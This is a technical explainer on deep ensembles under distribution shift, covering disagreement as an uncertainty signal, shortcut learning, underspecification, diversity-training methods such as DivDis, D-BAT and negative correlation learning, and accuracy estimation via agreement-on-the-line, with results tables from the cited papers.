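Total uncertainty is generally a safer score than disagreement for judging whether an answer is likely to be wrong. It is high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, and either may lead to an error. In Ovadia and colleagues' text experiment, the ensemble was the only method whose entropy was consistently higher on newsgroup topics missing from its training data. When they mixed those posts with ordinary ones and kept only the confident predictions, the ensemble had the best trade-off between the number of posts answered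 and accuracy.

Disagreement is more useful for deciding what to do about an uncertain input. A person may be no better than the networks at telling whether a scrawl is a 1 or a 7, so referring it to them wastes their time. When members are each confident in different answers, it is more likely that the training data did not settle the question and that an expert's label could. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore chose new training examples by how much the members' predictions differed. For the same reason, disagreement is attractive for language models, where a threshold on entropy would flag many sentences that merely have several good continuations.

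Low disagreement needs more careful interpretation because ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose an ensemble classifies 1,000 inputs from a new hospital and gets 100 wrong. The members disagree on 40 of these, and on the other 60 they all give the same wrong answer with the same high confidence. Referring every disagreement to a doctor can correct at most 40 errors. Lowering the disagreement threshold for referral would catch the other 60 only if the doctor also checked every correct answer on which the members agree just as closely.

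Such agreement is most likely to mislead when the members' errors have a common cause. Their training data may contain a misleading pattern, as with the cows on grass, or they may have started from the same pretrained network, like the reward models that all scored a long-winded reply highly. A shared architecture can have the same effect, as it did for the graph networks that estimated traffic speeds. Adding members of the same kind only makes this agreement look more convincing.

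Labels from the new setting can reveal whether the members agree on wrong answers. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen inputs on which the members agree and finds no errors, the error rate among such inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence. The sample has to come from the new hospital, because the members may agree on images from the training hospitals because they have learned the right answer, but agree on the new images for a different reason.

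## Whether diversity improves accuracy under distribution shift

In the earlier example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, so all the members of an ensemble may learn to rely on the grass. Suppose five such networks learn to tell cows from camels, and every camel in the training photographs stands on sand. Each network gives "camel" a probability of about 0.95 when shown a cow on a beach. The average is also about 0.95, so the ensemble is as wrong as its members, and adding a sixth network trained the same way would not help.

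A shortcut is a feature, like the grass, that predicts the label in the training data but not when the model is used. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a medical example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

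### Underspecification

A network that recognises the animals and a network that recognises the backgrounds both score 100% on the cow and camel photographs, so the training data don't determine which one training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave very differently on other data.

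One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early counts. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and less than 5% in the second. In their simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

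They then trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, and tested them on ordinary and shifted images:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
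| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones their accuracy varied about twenty times as much. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which networks would be most accurate under a given corruption. Larger networks pretrained on 300 million images were more accurate on every test, but their accuracy still varied with the seed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

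Models can also fail under shift because a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, a case that D'Amour and colleagues contrast with underspecification. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn in surgical ink around lesions they thought were cancerous. Their judgement may have used information that the photographs lack. If so, the most accurate classifier for those photographs would use the ink, and so would every good member of an ensemble. Diversity can help only if some other function fits the training data about as well without the shortcut.

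### What a new seed does not change

Even when such a function exists, training with new seeds may never produce it. D'Amour and colleagues caution that training 50 networks is not an exhaustive search, so the variation they measured is only a lower bound on how much solutions differ. Gradient-based training also tends to produce functions that rely on simple features, which is known as simplicity bias.

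Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, show how strongly networks can favour colour over shape. They trained ordinary networks on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, so colour and shape predicted the label equally well. When the networks were tested on digits with random colours, their average accuracy was 12.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing. If one training run in ten had learned to use shape, the average would have been close to 19%.

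These results are compatible with the large differences on pixelated images. A new seed changes many details of how a network processes an image, and this affects its accuracy on blurred or pixelated images. When one feature is far easier to learn than the rest, a new seed seems much less likely to change which feature the network mainly relies on. An ensemble can therefore average out weaknesses specific to one seed, but not a reliance on the same feature that the training method produces in every network.

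### Accuracy before and after the shift

Ensembles tend to be more accurate than their members on shifted data. This could be a special benefit of diversity, or ensembles could simply be better models in general. Abe and colleagues, whose test of disagreement as an uncertainty signal appears in the last section, tried to separate these explanations.

They relied on the fact that, for many kinds of shift, plotting networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data gives nearly a straight line. A model has "effective robustness" if it lies above this line, meaning that it does better on shifted data than its accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

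For example, suppose that single networks with 90% accuracy on ordinary images get 75% on shifted ones, and that those with 93% get 80%. An ensemble of the weaker networks might reach 93% on ordinary images and 80% on shifted ones. A single larger network with 93% accuracy on ordinary images would give the same five-point gain under shift. If the ensemble instead reached 84% on shifted images, its diversity would have improved accuracy under shift beyond what a better single network provides.

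Abe and colleagues compared ensembles of four networks with 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks when accuracy under shift was plotted against accuracy on the original distribution, and the coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. The result also held for cross-entropy, the Brier score and a measure of calibration, and for ensembles that combined different architectures, whose members one would expect to be more diverse.

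They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network. The two had nearly the same Brier score on both datasets, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer collection of similar photographs. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The correlation between these improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer photographs, so both approaches helped on largely the same images.

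Abe and colleagues found that a better single network could match the gain an ensemble makes over its members. This is compatible with Mariet's finding that more diverse ensembles tend to have lower loss under shift, because diversity determines the size of that gain. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a simple and reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult. Their result covers only shifts where accuracy before and after the shift are closely related, which is not true of every shift, as shown below.

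### Ensembles against one larger language model

Abe and colleagues compared models of equal accuracy, but a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between several smaller models and one larger one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied this choice for language models. In one comparison, they tested an ensemble of S members, each with N parameters, against a single model with S × N parameters trained on the same text. Both take about the same computation to train and run.

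The ensemble has the lower loss if its spread is larger than the improvement from making a single model S times as large. Both quantities shrink as N grows, but the spread shrinks more slowly in the reported fits. If that continues, ensembles will have the lower loss once N is large enough.

Their results for small byte-level models show the gap narrowing. All of these models trained on the same amount of text, and losses are in natural-log units per byte:

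| Ensemble of three | Ensemble's loss | Single model | Single model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million parameters each | 0.918 | 21 million parameters | 0.859 | 0.058 |
| 51 million parameters each | 0.795 | 170 million parameters | 0.764 | 0.031 |

The single models here are 11–12% larger than the combined members of each ensemble, which slightly exaggerates their advantage. The researchers estimated the larger ensemble's loss by interpolating between two checkpoints. Most ensembles of public models also had a higher loss than a single model with the same budget.

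The size at which ensembles would overtake single models is very uncertain. The projected range is 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member for the Pythia family, and 20 billion to 750 billion for the DataDecide family. In the DataDecide comparison, the ensemble and the single model used the same amount of training computation, and the single model trained on more text. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the irreducible loss, so the true uncertainty is larger.

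The result can also depend on which single model the ensemble is compared with. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined two DataDecide models of 371 million parameters and got a loss of 0.5594, lower than the 0.5650 of a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. But a 598-million-parameter model trained on more text, with almost the same total compute, matched the pair's loss of 0.5594. The models were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules, which makes the comparison less controlled.

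Ensembles did better on chess games, folk tunes, molecules and formal proofs than on web text. Their spread on this unusual text was often several times higher, and many of them beat a single model with the same budget. This suggests that some ensembles do better on unusual text than their results on web text would predict, which Abe and colleagues did not find for images. But the evidence about distribution shift is weak, because some of the models may have trained on similar text.

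Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see their results as contrary in spirit to those of Abe and colleagues. But on web text, the larger model mostly did better in their measurements, and their case for ensembles rests on extrapolation. They also cite Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that ensembles beat larger language models after many passes through the same data, with carefully tuned regularisation.

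### DivDis: independent predictions on unlabelled data

If new seeds all lead to the same shortcut, an alternative is to train the members to differ. This is difficult on the training photographs because every member has to label them correctly. The next section covers penalties that encourage differences there. Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled photographs from the new setting, where the members are free to disagree. If those photographs include cows on sand, a network that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds will give different answers.

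Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". Like the distillation method Hydra, it uses one network with a shared body and several heads. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = (cross-entropy of every head on the labelled data) + λ₁ · (sum of I over all pairs of heads) + λ₂ · (sum of R over all heads)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms, which use only the unlabelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions:

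I = KL(joint distribution of the two predictions ‖ product of their separate distributions)

This is not the mutual information from earlier sections, which is high when members disagree about one input. Here it measures, across many inputs, how well one head's prediction reveals the other's. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand:

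| One head relies on | The other head relies on | Photographs on which they agree | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 100% | 1 bit |
| Background | Background, with the answers swapped | 0% | 1 bit |
| Background | Animal | 50% | 0 bits |

Two heads that always contradict each other can still rely on the same feature, as in the middle row, so Lee and colleagues did not simply maximise disagreement. Minimising I favours heads that rely on unrelated features.

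A head could also make I zero by predicting "cow" for every unlabelled photograph. The term R prevents this. It is the KL divergence between the head's average prediction on the unlabelled data and the label proportions the researchers expect there.

The resulting heads fit the training data equally well, so someone still has to choose between them. DivDis finds the unlabelled inputs on which the heads differ most, has a person label a few of them, and keeps the head with the highest accuracy on those labels. The experiments usually used 16 labels, although a single label was enough in one test.

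The main test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training data, every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. The score is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst:

| Method, with two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the member that did best on the extra labels | 36.0% |
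| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between the two members of the ordinary ensemble hardly helped, which suggests that neither of the separate training runs had produced a model that could recognise the birds regardless of background.

DivDis has less of an advantage when the shortcut is imperfect. In the original version of the bird dataset, a few waterbirds appear on land. When the researchers tuned both methods for worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the background of each photograph, an earlier method called JTT reached 86.7% and DivDis reached 85.6%. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 62.5% and DivDis only to 81.0%. On a dataset of celebrity portraits, DivDis reached 55.0% with both kinds of tuning, while JTT reached 81.1% when tuned for worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

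### D-BAT: one network after another

Pagliardini and colleagues train separate networks in sequence, a method they call D-BAT. Network A trains in the ordinary way. Network B then trains on the same labelled data, with an added penalty for agreeing with A on the unlabelled data:

loss of B = cross-entropy on the labelled data + α · (agreement with A on the unlabelled data)

For two classes, the agreement on one input is

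−log[p_A(cow) · p_B(camel) + p_A(camel) · p_B(cow)]

The expression in brackets is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn at random from each network's output. If A gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when B also gives 0.9, 0.69 when B gives 0.5, and 0.20 when B gives 0.1.

Unlike DivDis, D-BAT rewards B for contradicting A, even on unlabelled photographs where A is right. If these include cows on grass, the reward pushes B towards calling them camels, while the labelled data push it towards calling them cows. The researchers prove that B learns the other feature in a simplified setting without this conflict, because the unlabelled data there contain only combinations of features missing from the training data.

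They tested pairs of networks on several shifts, using unlabelled data from the test distribution. The figures are accuracies in percent, and they chose the better D-BAT network by its accuracy on validation data:

| Test | Ordinary network | Better D-BAT network | Ordinary ensemble | D-BAT ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random colours | 12.3 | 90.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Birds and backgrounds | 86.0 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
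| Office and household objects in a new style | 50.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Tumour tissue from a new hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.9 | 91.9 |

D-BAT improved accuracy most on the coloured digits, where the shortcut predicted the labels perfectly in training but clearly failed on the unlabelled data. The improvement was also large on the tumour images, where the researchers had not planted a shortcut. DivDis also did well on this task, with an accuracy of 90.4%. D-BAT made little difference on the office and household objects.

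### Choosing a member and choosing the data

For the birds and the tumour images, the better D-BAT network was more accurate than the D-BAT ensemble. If one network relies on grass and the other on the animal, they may give "cow" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 for a cow on a beach. The average of 0.50 is better than a confident "camel", but worse than the 0.95 from the network that relies on the animal. When one member relies on the right feature and the other on a shortcut, picking the right member is better than averaging, but requires some labels or other knowledge of the task.

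The average of 0.50 is still useful as a sign that the members disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of other things. Ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensembles' highest probability was usually below 0.7. On the five training classes, D-BAT ensembles were slightly less accurate (91.2% versus 92%).

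Both methods assume that the unlabelled data include examples where the shortcut fails. If the new photographs also show only cows on grass and camels on sand, recognising animals and recognising backgrounds give the same answers on all of them, so splitting the two between different heads or networks does not lower the training loss. The penalty then pushes the members towards differences unrelated to the task.

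Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way the method can fail. If images from the new hospital have a different colour, detecting that colour may be easier for network B than learning a new sign of cancer. B can then lower its loss by agreeing with A on images like the training images and disagreeing with A on the rest.

D-BAT's unlabelled data need not come from the test distribution, but accuracy was higher in two tests when it did. On tumour images, D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different hospital. In the other test, each image joined a digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and only the photograph determined the correct answer. D-BAT reached 73.3% with unlabelled data from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when the photographs in the unlabelled data showed other subjects, such as frogs and cats. Ordinary networks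 scored 50%, the same as guessing.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Disagreement can also help estimate how accurate an ensemble's members are on unlabelled data, even if it doesn't make the ensemble more accurate. As an earlier section showed, two networks that each have an error rate of e can disagree on anything from none of the inputs to a share of 2e. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two training runs with different seeds usually disagree on a share close to e. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

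They proved that the two are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated in a particular sense. Suppose that 80% of all possible training runs label a certain kind of image "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two runs picked at random disagree with probability

0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32

If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and 20% are dogs. A random run then mislabels an image with probability 0.32, which is also the probability that two random runs disagree. If only half of the images were cats, the error rate would be 0.50, but the disagreement would still be 0.32.

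The proof also applies to shifted data, but only if the ensemble is calibrated on those data, and checking calibration requires labels. Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Pretrained networks approximately satisfied it for 9 of the 12 ways to train on one style and test on another. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. In the example of cows on grass, the failure would be extreme if every run called the cow on the beach a camel, because the disagreement rate would be zero and the error rate would be 100%.

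D'Amour and colleagues reported figures that allow another check. The pretrained networks in this table all started from the same pretrained weights:

| Networks and test images | Disagreement | Average error | Disagreement ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, ImageNet | 16.0% | 24.1% | 0.66 |
| Trained from scratch, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 74.1% | 0.69 |
| Pretrained, ImageNet | 6.4% | 13.8% | 0.46 |
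| Pretrained, ObjectNet | 25.3% | 48.0% | 0.53 |

Disagreement was always well below the error rate, especially for the pretrained networks. But for each kind of network, the ratio of disagreement to error was similar on ordinary and shifted images. One could therefore measure this ratio on ordinary images, where labels are available, and use it to correct the error estimate for shifted images.

### Agreement-on-the-line

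Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) made this correction more systematic in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. They used the straight line that relates accuracy before and after a shift. Finding that line directly requires labels for the shifted data, but agreement, the share of inputs to which two networks give the same label, often follows almost the same line and can be measured without labels.

The method has three steps. One first measures how often each pair of networks agrees on ordinary data and on shifted data. Next, one fits

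Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on ordinary data) + b

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, makes the relationship straighter. Finally, one puts a network's accuracy on ordinary data into the same formula to estimate its accuracy on the shifted data.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs like those in CIFAR-10, the fit gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the formula gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to accuracies measured with labels gives 87.9%.

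| Shift | Fit of accuracy line (R²) | Fit of agreement line (R²) | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

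Where the lines fit well, the estimates were off by 2% or less on average. The method doesn't require calibration, and it works for pairs with different architectures. For other kinds of models, such as random forests, accuracy before and after the shift still followed a line, but agreement followed a different one. Nobody has fully explained why neural networks differ in this way.

On the wildlife and tumour images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. A poor fit for agreement can therefore serve as a warning, again without labels, that the estimate may be wrong. Among the natural datasets, D-BAT also improved accuracy most on the tumour images. This is consistent with the poor fit, because if networks with the same accuracy at the old hospitals differ widely at the new one, there is more to gain from finding the right network.

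### Foundation models with a new head

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly for their task. Networks fine-tuned from the same model may remain so similar that they agree almost as often on shifted data as on ordinary data. The agreement line then lies close to the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, so the method predicts almost no loss of accuracy.

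*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make fine-tuned copies differ. One gives each copy a new final layer, or head, with its own random starting weights. Another changes the order of the training examples, and the last gives each copy a different random 10% of them. These are the average errors of the resulting accuracy estimates, as percentages of the true score:

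| Test | Random heads | Different order | Different examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line, although all three sources of randomness worked for networks trained from scratch over many passes. A plausible reason, at least when only the head is trained, is that training changes the head's weights only in directions spanned by the training examples' features. The random starting weights remain in other directions and can affect predictions on shifted inputs.

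The method's built-in warning can fail when the networks are too much alike. On the image tests, agreement among the copies that differed only in the order or choice of examples also closely followed a straight line, but it was the wrong line, so a good fit does not guarantee a good estimate. Even with random heads, the relative error of 14.6% is about nine percentage points when the true accuracy is 60%.

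Fine-tuning several different foundation models is another option. It worked for language tasks, where models pretrained on different text datasets fell on the same line. Image models are less suitable because those pretrained on different datasets can be equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differ in accuracy on shifted ones.

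## Training members to differ, and what it costs

DivDis and D-BAT reward members for differing on unlabelled data where a shortcut fails. Developers often lack such data, but they can instead reward differences on the training examples or on artificial inputs, or give each member a different architecture or training recipe.

### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, trained all the networks of an ensemble at the same time and added a diversity term to each one's squared error. Apart from constant factors, the loss of member m on one example is

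(fₘ − y)² + λ · (fₘ − f̄) · [sum of (fⱼ − f̄) over all other members j]

Here y is the target, f̄ is the members' average prediction and λ is the weight of the diversity term. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the sum in brackets always equals −(fₘ − f̄). The whole term is therefore −λ(fₘ − f̄)², a reward for being far from the average. Averaging the loss over the members gives

average member error − λ · spread

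By the ambiguity decomposition, the spread is the average member error minus the ensemble's error, so the same loss is

(1 − λ) · average member error + λ · ensemble error

At λ = 0, each network trains separately. At λ = 1, only the ensemble's error counts, and the networks train as if they were parts of one large network. Values in between mix the two. The table gives the loss for two sets of predictions from an earlier section, both with an average of 11:

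| Members' predictions (target 10) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 11, 14 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 5, 11, 17 | 25 | 13 | 1 | −3.8 |

When λ is below 1, the loss is lower for the set of predictions closer to the target. At λ = 1, it is the same for both sets. Above 1, it is lower for the wider set, and the members can reduce it without limit by moving their predictions further apart. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that this also happens with other unbounded losses, including cross-entropy, so λ should not exceed 1.

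The weight also changes the direction in which training moves each member. The slope of the loss with respect to fₘ is proportional to

(1 − λ)(fₘ − y) + λ(f̄ − y)

At λ = 0, training raises the low member's prediction from 8 toward the target of 10. At λ = 1, the slope depends only on the ensemble's prediction, which is 1 too high, so training lowers all three members' predictions, including the 8 that was already too low.

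Liu and Yao reported that their method produced ensembles that generalise well. Later experiments with much larger networks have mostly not repeated that success.

### Small and large classifiers

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, with three networks per ensemble on ImageNet and four on the others. They added a reward or a penalty for diversity to the average member loss and varied its weight. They measured diversity by the Jensen gap, the variance of the probabilities for the correct class, and two forms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With the Jensen gap, the loss is the cross-entropy version of negative correlation learning.

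The effect depended on the size of the networks. The small ones were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10.

| Change to the loss | Ensembles of small networks | Ensembles of large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for diversity | Better in 73% of 86 cases | Worse in 61% of 134 cases, no significant change in 29% |
| Penalty for diversity | Worse in 56% of 82 cases, unchanged in 40% | As good or better in 74% of 149 cases |

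On ImageNet, an ensemble of three separately trained ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy. Rewarding diversity during training lowered this to 71.10% at λ = 0.5 and 70.16% at λ = 0.9. A small penalty for diversity made almost no difference (71.37%). Accuracy on the newer CIFAR-10.1 photographs followed the same pattern as accuracy on ordinary test images, so the reward did not help under that shift either.

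Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large classifiers are already confident and correct on most inputs. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's loss is 0.010. They can disagree more only if at least one gives the correct class a lower probability. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises to 0.114. To keep the average at 0.99, the other three would each need a probability of 1.12, which is impossible. When members predict unbounded numbers instead, one that is too high can offset another that is too low.

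A reward would still help if it separated the members only on inputs that they would otherwise get wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which inputs those are. The researchers found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward had produced the most diversity. This was also true for small networks, but they are less often confident and correct, so the reward has fewer correct predictions to disrupt and more errors on which to separate the members.

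Two further results fit this account. Rewarding diversity could help large ensembles that predicted numbers, and it did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions. It is less clear why penalizing diversity is mostly harmless in large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces variance as a larger network would, but they did not test this.

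### The same reward in language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to recover some of the spread that language models lose when they share most of their training. They copied a small model after 62.5% of its training and rewarded the copy for differing from the original, which continued to train as usual. At λ = 1, the copy's training directly minimised the loss of the pair's geometric pool. These are the results for models with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte:

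| Pair of models | Average member loss | Spread | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late copy, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late copy, λ = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| Late copy, λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Late copy, λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Separate from the start | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

With λ = 1, the reward nearly tripled the spread, but the ensemble's loss fell by only 0.0006 because the average member's loss rose by almost as much as the spread did. The researchers repeated the test at three larger sizes, up to 51 million parameters. Across the four sizes, the spread grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, and the rise in average member loss equalled 93% to 106% of the increase in spread. With ordinary averaging of probabilities, the ensemble became worse at every size.

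Training the members separately produced even more spread without making the individual members worse. The experiment had only one pair at each size, and the diversity reward began late in training, so rewarding diversity from the start might still help.

### Why training the combined loss fails

At λ = 1, the training loss is the ensemble's own loss, which is also what developers measure in use. One might expect this joint training to work best. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with separate training for eight architectures on ImageNet, and separate training was more accurate every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. These are five of the eight:

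| Architecture | Members | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.4% | 57.3% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.3% | 42.7% |

At λ = 1, predictions of 5, 11 and 17 have the same loss as three predictions of 11, so the loss does not keep individual members near the target. One member's predictions can drift upwards as long as another's drift downwards by the same amount. This increases the spread even though the members have learned nothing different. Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion".

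They looked for it in ensembles that predicted numbers from tables of data, such as weather records, and raised λ gradually from 0 to 1. On test data, the spread stayed low for most values of λ, then rose sharply as λ approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.

Next, they removed each member's constant offset, meaning the average difference between its predictions and the ensemble's. These offsets add up to zero, so removing them doesn't change the ensemble's predictions. Near λ = 1, this typically removed about half of the spread. The other half may be real diversity, or it may come from offsets that vary with the input.

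Finally, they dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random. If the members' distortions cancel, removing some members should expose the others' distortions. The test error did rise steeply near λ = 1 but barely changed at lower values of λ.

Distortions that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between test and training loss was consistently larger for jointly trained ensembles across six repetitions. The direct evidence of offsetting comes from the tasks with numerical targets, so its role in the ImageNet results is a plausible inference. Most of the damage appeared close to λ = 1, and Jeffares and colleagues suggest partly joint training may still be worth exploring. In Abe and colleagues' ImageNet test, however, even λ = 0.5 was slightly harmful for the large classifiers.

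### Rewarding differences away from the training data

A reward on the training examples acts where the members already have the right answers. A reward on other inputs might leave those answers alone. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, used the loss

average member loss on the training data − γ · (average variance of the members' predictions on random inputs)

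They drew the random inputs uniformly from all possible inputs, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. They were concerned that the members of a small ensemble can agree by chance far from the training data, which makes the ensemble's guess look certain.

They tested ensembles of four networks that predicted numbers. One task was to predict how strongly 38 proteins bind to short DNA sequences, with only 300 training sequences per protein. Another was to estimate people's ages from 2,000 photographs. The table gives the loss on shifted test inputs, where lower is better and values can be negative:

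| Shifted test inputs | Ordinary ensemble | Negative correlation | Variance on training inputs | Variance on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences with the strongest binding | 0.749 | 0.736 | 0.733 | 0.715 |
| DNA sequences made mostly of the bases G and C | −0.694 | −0.681 | −0.695 | −0.701 |
| Photographs of the oldest people | 1.310 | 1.173 | 1.263 | 1.129 |

Rewarding variance on random inputs gave the lowest loss in all three rows, and it also did slightly better than the ordinary ensemble on familiar inputs. The advantage was small on the sequences rich in G and C, where training on slightly altered examples did equally well. Jain and colleagues chose γ by the loss on validation data, which guards against a large increase in loss on familiar inputs, but they did not hold the members' accuracy constant. Their results are compatible with those of Abe and colleagues, who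 found that a reward could help when the members predict numbers.

*Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* applies the idea to classification. It computes the diversity reward on images of random noise, and the reward is highest when the members' score vectors for an image are at right angles to each other. The researchers trained five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary and heavily corrupted photographs. Some ensembles had separate members, some had members that shared their early layers, and some were BatchEnsembles, whose members share nearly all their weights.

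| Ensemble | Ordinary photographs: without → with reward | Corrupted photographs: without → with reward | Calibration error on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate members | 93.6% → 93.3% | 54.3% → 57.9% | 0.170 → 0.134 |
| Shared early layers | 91.9% → 91.6% | 52.3% → 54.5% | 0.234 → 0.213 |
| BatchEnsemble | 90.5% → 90.4% | 51.2% → 54.5% | 0.285 → 0.175 |

The reward raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by two to four points and lowered it on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. The two kinds of ensemble that share weights, when trained with the reward, were about as accurate on corrupted photographs as five ordinary separate networks. Both did better with two members and the reward than with five members and no reward. Negative correlation learning on the training photographs gave no such improvement and sometimes made training unstable.

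It is less certain that diversity caused the improvement. The main results give the accuracy of the ensembles but not of their members, so the improvement may have come from each member becoming more robust. Some corruptions add noise to the photographs, and training on images of noise could help with those directly. When the researchers replaced the noise with real photographs from other classes, the ensemble with shared early layers had an accuracy of 52.0% on corrupted images, no better than without the reward. If making members differ on unfamiliar inputs were enough, real photographs should have helped too. The researchers suspect instead that an endless supply of new noise images works better than a fixed set of photographs.

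### Looking at different parts of an image

Networks might also make different errors if they relied on different parts of an image. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) encourages this with saliency maps, which mark the regions that most affect a network's score for a class. The paper's method, SDDE, computes a map for each member during training and penalizes similarity between the maps.

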